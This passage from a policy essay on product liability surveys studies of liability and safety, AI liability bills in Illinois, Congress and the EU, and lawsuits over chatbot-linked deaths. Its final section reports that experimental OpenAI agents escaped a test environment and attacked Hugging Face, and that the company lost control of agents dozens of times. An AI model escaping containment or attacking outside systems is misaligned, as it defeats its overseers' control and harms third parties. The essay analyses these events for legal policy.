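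The study does not show whether makers became less careful with new designs. They had little reason to, because the act left them liable for the first 18 years and removed only later costs. At a 7% interest rate, a dollar owed 18 years from now costs only about 30 cents today.

Pilots' associations lobbied for the act even though it took away their members' right to sue, because they feared that makers would leave the market. The old rule may also have made flying more dangerous for pilots by keeping older planes in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, sales of new planes collapsed, and the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Recession also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain all of that aging.

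### Hospitals after states capped damages

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what victims of medical malpractice could receive for noneconomic losses such as pain. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after such caps.

The study compared the five states with 26 others, using hospital discharge records from 1999 to 2010 and 22 measures of patient safety. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that injuries rose by about 16%, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31%. Injuries rose gradually and deaths did not measurably rise, according to the online law journal Jotwell's review of an earlier draft. The gradual rise in injuries is what one would expect if hospitals slowly put less money and attention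 into safety.

According to the same review, the result is somewhat surprising. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, insurers pay most successful claims, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on that doctor's own record. Hospitals may respond more than individual doctors do, because a large hospital faces claims every year.

The main weakness is that only five states adopted caps, all within about two years. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that another change in health care in those states could have produced the same pattern.

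Most other research has not found that caps harm patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reached that conclusion in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms. A hospital association funded the review, but a more important problem, which the authors acknowledge, is that many studies are too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a moderate one. Needleman makes the same objection to a 2020 review of 37 studies, in which nearly all the tort reform estimates pointed toward worse care but most were not statistically significant.

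Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied a change in the other direction, in which some states began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care. Treatment in those states seemed to improve. The study found no decline in quality after states capped damages. Both results fit Shavell's model of negligence, in which a cap matters only if it makes paying for accidents cheaper than meeting the standard.

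The hospital and aircraft findings can both be right, because a pilot can reduce the risk of an accident, for example by skipping a night flight, while a patient under anesthetic can do nothing to prevent a surgical error. Ending the aircraft maker's liability gave pilots more reason to be careful. Capping damages in hospitals gave less reason to be careful to the only people who could have prevented the injury.

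### The suppliers who abandoned implant makers

Liability can also affect which products exist. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants.

For these suppliers, implants were a tiny market with a large legal risk. A company that earns $100,000 a year from selling to implant makers will stop if it sees a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million legal bill, because the expected cost is $500,000 a year. Several suppliers did stop selling to implant makers, including some whose devices had nothing to do with the lawsuits.

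Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect using US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants and found that patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests the cause was the loss of materials rather than a general fear of implants. DuPont and other suppliers kept patenting polymers as before.

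Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998. It protects suppliers from suits over implants they did not design or make, though they can still be liable if their material fails to meet the agreed specifications. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years after the Act passed. Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, since much else could have changed in that time.

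They estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure does not account for injuries that some of those devices might have caused. The study therefore shows that liability reduced invention, but not that the reduction was too large.

Like channeling in nuclear power, the act protects suppliers and leaves the company closest to the product liable. But it created no compensation fund, so patients may recover little if another implant maker goes bankrupt. Galasso and Luo think suppliers could also abandon risky customers in AI and robotics, where start-ups may depend on large companies for general-purpose inputs.

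### Lawsuits and research spending

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large US manufacturers' liability insurance costs with their research spending in the 1980s and found that higher liability costs were usually associated with more research. At the average level of liability, research spending relative to sales was 15% higher than it would have been without liability, but very high liability costs reduced it. As lawsuits become more expensive, firms have more reason to research safer products, but if the cost rises far enough, the product itself becomes unattractive.

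This comparison of firms at a single point in time cannot rule out other explanations. For example, companies with complicated new products may spend more on research and also attract more claims.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. It reports that a firm facing mass litigation was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the disputed category during the lawsuits, which lasted seven years on average. Applications then recovered. Other categories were unaffected, and the firms did not patent less. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

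A dangerous defect might lead to both a lawsuit and a pause in new products, even if the lawsuit didn't cause the pause. To address this, the study used *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. The ruling made lawsuits over those devices less common for reasons unrelated to any new defect, and the results still pointed to litigation as a cause of the slowdown. It is harder to tell whether lawsuits led to the safer designs, because engineers also learn from the injuries themselves.

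### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that product liability is often not worth its cost. Customers avoid products they believe are dangerous, and regulators already set safety standards for cars, drugs and many other goods, so the benefit of liability is only the safety it adds beyond that. Researchers had studied only a few widely sold products, and for those they found no measurable improvement in safety.

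The same reasoning applies to compensation, since health insurance and public programs already cover many victims' losses. Suppose lawsuits pay victims $100 million and cost another $110 million to run, in line with the legal costs mentioned earlier. If insurers would have paid the victims anyway, the lawsuits benefit society only if the harm they prevent, minus the cost of the added precautions, exceeds $110 million.

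Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this argument fails even on its own terms, because a few studies that found no safety benefit come nowhere near proving that none exists. They added that Polinsky and Shavell overlook other benefits of product liability, and they called the case for some form of it "really quite easy".

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their calculation. Goldberg and Zipursky are known for the view that tort law exists to let people hold those who wronged them accountable, and a cheaper insurance payment would not do that.

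The factual disagreement is harder to resolve because the three sources of safety affect one another. Lawsuits can reveal company documents that customers and regulators then act on, so a market that seems to work well without liability may be relying on it. The device study found that public reports of injuries, in turn, made lawsuits more likely. A study that holds regulation constant will miss both effects.

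Polinsky and Shavell do not call for abolishing product liability immediately. They consider it more useful for products that are not widely sold, because customers and regulators pay little attention to those products.

### Where liability adds the most

Polinsky and Shavell also accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes, because market pressure does not protect them. The aviation act's exception for people on the ground follows the same logic. But the studies here mostly concern pilots, patients and other users of a product or service, so the claim that liability matters most for bystanders rests more on economic theory than on measurement.

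Liability should also be more valuable where regulation is weak. Helland and Tabarrok warn that their result may not apply outside aviation, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information. Cutting liability is riskier when no agency understands the hazard well enough to set a standard.

Liability also works best when it falls on whoever can reduce the risk. DuPont did not design jaw implants, so suing it did little to improve them. When two parties can both reduce a risk, dividing the loss between them weakens each one's incentive to do so, as with the compensatory damages in the Benavides case. A negligence rule can avoid this problem because the maker takes care to escape liability, and the owner, who then bears the whole loss, has reason to take care too. A passenger in a driverless taxi has almost no control over a crash, so ending the company's liability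 would not lead passengers to compensate by taking more care, as pilots seem to have done.

### Why none of this isolates timing

Congress and the states made these changes after lawsuits or insurance costs had become a political problem. The studies compare more liability with less, so they provide little evidence on whether the same rule would have worked better if it had come earlier. To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher would need to compare places that adopted the same rule for the same hazard before the first serious accident with places that adopted it afterward.

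The aviation study comes closest to testing whether advance notice matters. For planes already over 18 years old in 1994, the loss of liability was largely a surprise, while owners of younger planes knew years ahead that it was coming. Accidents fell by about 11% in both groups, which suggests that advance notice made little difference to how people flew. But pilots can change their habits quickly, whereas a company that must commit to a design years before selling it has to act on the rule it expects, so notice could matter much more there.

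Comparing whole industries does not solve the problem. Suppose three of six technologies had early liability statutes, three had late ones, and the three with early statutes turned out to be the safest. If timing had no effect and every safety ranking were equally likely, this result would occur by chance one time in 20. A less clear-cut result would be weaker evidence.

The ranking would also be questionable. There is no common scale for comparing a reactor meltdown with an online threat or a sore shoulder. Some laws, such as the 1851 shipowners' act, count as early or late depending on which accident is counted as the first. Industries also do not receive early statutes at random. Nuclear companies sought one because the possible losses were so large, so someone comparing industries could mistake the danger of the technology for an effect of the law. Estimates of the nuclear subsidy do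 not help because they do not measure how much care companies take.

Regulation often changes at the same time, as it did for nuclear operators after Three Mile Island. Even research on the 50 states has trouble isolating the effect of one law. Donohue and Ho, in *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, found that standard before-and-after comparisons of states with and without caps gave very different answers depending on how the researcher set up the model. They proposed checking how often an equally large effect would appear if caps were assigned to states at random, and with that method they found no evidence that caps changed the number of claims. Shipping, vaccines and websites have far less in common than the states, which share a legal system and have similar hospitals.

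## Liability bills for frontier AI

Legislators are choosing liability rules for AI before there is better evidence on when to set them. AI has not yet caused a mass-casualty disaster, so a law passed now on who pays for one would be a pre-incident statute. The same law would come late for smaller harms. Several bills followed teenagers' deaths after conversations with chatbots, or break-ins by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own).

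Until a bill passes, ordinary tort law applies, but exactly how is unclear. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents show who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful its developer must be. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, especially in the liability of model developers. California has settled one small point by barring defendants, since January 2026, from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

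### The Illinois shield

Illinois SB 3444 would block the largest claims against AI developers, those for a "critical harm," unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), as the bill is titled, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

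A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also result from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. New York's legislature used almost the same definition in 2025 to describe the dangers that developers must guard against.

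To qualify for the liability shield, a developer must publish a safety protocol and a report summarizing its test results, though it can redact trade secrets from both. It must also have "adhered to" the protocol before releasing the model. Munis (2026) objects in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that nothing in the bill enforces the safety plan. But victims' lawyers could enforce it after a disaster, because a developer that broke its protocol would lose the shield. The bigger weakness is that the protocol needs only a high-level summary of the tests, so a developer could protect itself by promising less. The adherence requirement also would not cover promises to monitor a model after release.

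The bill also allows exceptions to these conditions. A developer need not publish anything new if it foresees no material difference in risk from a model it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol also qualifies if it agrees to be bound by the EU's safety code for general-purpose AI, or lets a federal agency test its models. A developer that qualifies through the EU code does not have to prove that it followed the code.

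The threshold can weaken a developer's incentive to reduce deaths. Suppose courts award $5 million per death and a careless developer meets the bill's conditions. The developer could owe $450 million for a chemical attack that kills 90 people and seriously injures no one else, but would owe nothing for one that kills 150. A safeguard that reduced the deaths from 150 to 90 would therefore increase what the developer owes.

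OpenAI testified for the bill. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI's representative warned that a patchwork of state requirements could create friction without making anyone much safer. The company also said the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. But an Illinois liability shield would do little to make the law uniform, because people hurt elsewhere could often sue under another state's law. The shield might help developers more as a model for other legislatures.

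Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", although the shield would have protected Anthropic too. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Munis interviewed, said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on fault. Weil argued that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about extreme risks. An advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as PPC Land describes it, left out the disclosures that developers would make in return.

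Illinois would have gained little from those disclosures, because California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which goes further than SB 3444 by requiring annual independent audits and doesn't shield developers from residents' claims. Cunningham had conceded in April that the final bill was unlikely to include sweeping liability relief. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, after several deadline extensions. SB 3444 will lapse in January 2027 unless the legislature revives it.

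### Protection for certified developers and professional tools

Under Dean Ball's 2025 plan for private governance, the government would license private expert bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would not face tort claims when customers misused its models. If the government revoked a certifier's license, the developers it had certified would lose this protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The plan still depends on the government noticing lax certification before a disaster exposes it.

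California SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, turned this idea into a bill. An early version gave certified developers a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year. Ball's own draft federal statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), instead aims, among other things, to "clarify and reinforce the common law" and to hold off a patchwork of state rules during a three-year national "learning period".

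Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower immunity in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect AI developers from liability for errors that arise when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses an AI product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and explain its limits to the professionals who use it. The bill would preempt state claims that fall within the immunity, but the version introduced in the Senate would still allow claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

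Supporters can point to drug law, where a manufacturer usually fulfills its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. But a doctor who can reject a model's bad suggestion still cannot correct the model. Suppose a flaw injures one patient at each of 500 clinics, causing $100,000 of harm each time, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. The fix would prevent $50 million of harm, but no single clinic would pay for it. The clinics could jointly demand better terms or stop buying the product, but only once they recognized the pattern.

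### Bills that make claims easier to win

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and two more senators had joined them by March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. Under the bill, a victim could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, with strict liability for such a defect.

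The act's definition of design includes the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors". In a careless-design case, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, much as Ramakrishnan proposes. Developers could not use contracts to waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. Meeting a government safety standard would count in a developer's favor but would not defeat a claim. States could provide stronger protection.

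The act leaves some large questions open. A victim who alleges careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but the act sets no such test for the strict liability claim. Courts would have to decide whether victims could avoid the test by claiming strict liability instead. The act also defines "claimant" to include companies, yet its list of who may sue contains only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital might have no claim.

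Durbin argues that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The Senate Judiciary Committee lists the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, among the bill's endorsers. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings treat chatbots as responsible for deaths although no court had yet established liability. The bill is less radical than this dispute suggests. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that usually favors business.

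Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a longer draft in March 2026. It combines a duty of care for developers with product liability claims and would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The repeal would end the argument over whether Section 230's immunity covers text that a model writes, but it would also remove that immunity from every other online service that relies on it.

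Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of her CLAIM Act in October 2026. The name is short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. Her bill would make developers strictly liable for harm their AI agents cause, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also help third parties sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The economic case for liability is strongest when the victims are third parties.

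Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, chose a more lenient standard in a bill about hacking by AI agents. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The bill would also apply criminal hacking penalties to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Current hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agent to break in.

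State legislatures face similar choices. *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes an Illinois bill, SB 3590, that would apply product liability to AI, and other state proposals that would protect companies that follow recognized risk management practices. Safety advocates have adopted the industry tactic of circulating model bills. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would classify frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

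### The argument over wider liability

Developers mainly object that they do not control what customers do with a general-purpose model. The customer writes the instructions, connects the model to other software and decides what it may do there. Making the developer pay for all the harm could weaken the customer's reason to be careful, as the aircraft study suggests. It could also lead developers to withhold models from people who would use them well. When OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, it warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

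Supporters reply that the developer is often the only party able to fix the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms. The difficulty of proving carelessness supports either strict liability or stronger rights to obtain documents, and stronger document rights would cost careful developers less. The shifting of liability supports limits on such contracts, like those in the LEAD Act, whatever standard of fault applies.

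The Trump administration has argued both for and against developer liability. In the policy framework it sent Congress in March 2026, it opposed holding developers liable for third parties' misuse and warned against open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. These positions are compatible only if Bessent meant liability that excludes such misuse, which would leave out many of the worst cases.

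### One attack under three rules

Suppose a developer publishes its safety protocol and test report but carelessly skips a test of whether its new model can help someone make a chemical weapon. A criminal uses the model to make one and kills 150 people, whose families sue the developer.

| Rule | What the families must prove | What the published report does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Carelessness that caused the deaths | Serves as evidence for either side | Uncertain |
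| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness or a dangerous defect that caused the deaths | Serves as evidence for either side | Better chance than today |
| SB 3444, if the protocol promised the test | The same as under current law | Does not protect the developer, which broke its protocol | Uncertain |
| SB 3444, if the protocol did not promise the test | Intent or recklessness | Helps the developer qualify for immunity | The developer wins |

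Under current law, the families would argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test. The developer would answer that the criminal's decision, not the missing test, caused the deaths. Courts often accept that defense, but they may reject it when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. The developer's safety report might show that it had foreseen such an attack.

The families would also have to show that the test would have made a difference. Suppose it had a 70% chance of revealing the danger, and the safeguard added as a result had a 70% chance of stopping the criminal. The chance that skipping the test caused the deaths is then 49%, just below what a civil court requires. Under the LEAD Act's strict liability claim, the families would not need to prove what the test would have revealed. If the court accepted that a model without the safeguard was defective,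 they would only have to show that the safeguard would probably have worked, and its 70% chance of stopping the criminal would meet that standard.

The LEAD Act also helps the families by covering products that are dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". But they would still fail to prove causation under either law if the criminal would probably have succeeded with another company's model.

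Under SB 3444, the outcome could depend on whether the developer had promised the test in its protocol. If it had, it would ordinarily lose the shield and face the same uncertain negligence suit as today, though a developer that had signed up to the EU code or a federal testing agreement could argue that it still qualified for the shield. If the protocol never mentioned the test, carelessness alone would not make the developer liable. The families would have to find evidence of worse conduct, such as managers releasing the model after staff warned them about chemical weapons.

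Whether SB 3444 applies also depends on the weapon. If the criminal had used the model to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, the deaths would not count as a critical harm, and the bill would not affect the families' claims.

### Duties that only the government can enforce

California SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, but victims could not have sued under the bill. The civil penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million.

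Anthropic first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including less enforcement before harm occurred, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky settings. That objection is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where the danger comes from what the model can do, regardless of who deploys it.

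In Illinois, Anthropic supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with child protection. Munis reports that the bill would have made developers liable for a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. *HB4705*, a House bill with much the same contents, relies on audits and civil penalties. Illinois eventually enacted a different bill, SB 315. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that state officials can enforce this law but victims cannot sue under it. Victims may still be able to use a violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

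US Senate negotiators spent September 2026 negotiating a federal duty of care for AI developers. Developers would have to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

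Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Anthropic then offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let the government act against a model only when the model posed an imminent, catastrophic risk (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). The company has thus opposed immunity from victims' claims while seeking limits on regulators' power. Under that combination, controlling AI risks would depend more on tort law.

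### Preemption, and the new Congress

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later proposals have been narrower. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from specifically regulating how companies develop models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

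The draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), but it might not preserve state statutes. If a legislature made developers strictly liable for careless training, a developer could argue that the statute regulated development and so did not survive, whereas the same rule from a judge would. The draft could therefore favor court precedents set after an incident over statutes passed before one, at least at the state level. It would also have undone SB 3444 if Illinois had passed it, because the bill's liability shield would end once federal law imposed overlapping duties.

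Like Ball's plan, the draft relies on licensed private bodies to check developers' safety work, but it gives developers no immunity in return. Developers would face an audit every six months, and the audit and disclosure duties would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that technology companies praised the limits on state law, while consumer groups criticized them. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

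The Senate's draft would override state AI laws too. Negotiators have published no text, so it is unclear whether tort claims would survive. Even with a savings clause, a developer might argue that the government had approved its model by declining to block it. Medical device makers won a similar argument in *Riegel*, although the FDA's review of those devices was far more detailed than anything the government now does for AI.

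A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked senators in September to set minimum federal standards and let states adopt stricter ones. States could then keep experimenting, but developers would still face different rules in different states.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. All pending federal bills expire then, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Two of those sponsors, Durbin and Lummis, are leaving the Senate. Trahan's party will control the House committee that handles most AI bills. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee is likely to lead that committee. That senator released a plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day as the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

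A broad federal shield now looks unlikely, and Democrats can demand more in exchange for preemption. They still need President Trump's signature, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Bessent's statements suggest a deal on liability is possible, but the administration prefers existing law to new rules. If the two sides cannot agree, state courts will continue to decide most claims.

### Europe's two directives

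In 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, one on product liability and one on AI liability. The AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had called the directive unnecessary alongside the new product liability rules. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, said that dropping it would benefit big technology companies.

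The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability to software from December 2026. It applies to AI but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Businesses cannot claim under it, so if an AI agent shut down a bank, the bank would need another legal basis for its claim.

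The directive also gives victims some of the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal offered. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose documents, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Unless the country has removed this defense, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Frontier developers may use this defense often, because even experts struggle to predict what a new model can do.

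A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. But courts judge a product by its reasonably foreseeable use, and they have not yet decided whether making a weapon counts. The families in the chemical attack might therefore lose in Europe as well.

Europe has widened liability for AI before a catastrophe, through a law that covers products in general. A developer that signs the EU's safety code remains strictly liable there if its model proves defective, whereas under Illinois's SB 3444, signing the code could have helped it qualify for immunity from the largest claims.

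## AI injury lawsuits and the incidents of 2026

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, but families have been suing over individual deaths linked to chatbots since 2024. Break-ins by AI agents fall somewhere between the two. Like the Three Mile Island accident, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents caused much more public alarm than injury.

RAND's 2024 primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, appeared before the first chatbot death suit. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers were especially exposed to lawsuits under existing law if they fell short of the industry's best safety practices. They were less sure how courts would treat harm caused by people who misuse a model, and thought states might differ markedly.

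### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to fictional characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She argued that the app was defective, that the companies had been careless, and that nobody had warned her of the danger.

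In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so Conway did not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas its characters expressed. She also found that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk, which gave the companies a duty of care. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that a model's output is speech.

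In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry. He rejects the distinction between design and content, as he does in the social media cases, but that distinction is fairly clear for age checks and reporting tools. Goldman also thought the First Amendment barred governments from requiring age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites.

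Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because engineers had allegedly built the first version of the model at Google. Goldman fears that companies supplying models could become strictly liable for what others build with them, and would stop supplying them. Implant makers lost their suppliers in much the same way. But the ruling relied partly on an allegation that Google had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app, and a company that only sells access to a model would not be doing that.

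Like Meta, the defendants had no automatic right to appeal before the case ended (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The parties settled in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available.

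Character.AI made its biggest product change before it settled, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations with its characters. By then the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and senators were proposing to ban them for minors, so the lawsuit was only one of several pressures on the company.

### Raine v. OpenAI and its successors

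Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it for months. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their strict liability claim is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also claim negligence and wrongful death.

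OpenAI denies that it caused the death and attributes it partly to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It says that its terms prohibited using the service for self-harm and required minors to have a parent's permission, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later. That September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters he was "encouraged" by the company's actions (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). Bonta was also reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, which gave the company another reason to respond quickly.

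On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and decide shared legal questions. In late 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

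One of the coordinated cases concerns a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a related federal suit or pause it while the state case proceeds (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)), so the two courts may reach different conclusions about the same deaths.

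Other plaintiffs have brought claims that don't involve suicide. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In June, Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states sued on October 14, filing separate complaints that shared lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble those Meta had just paid to settle.

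### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published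 detailed reports (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

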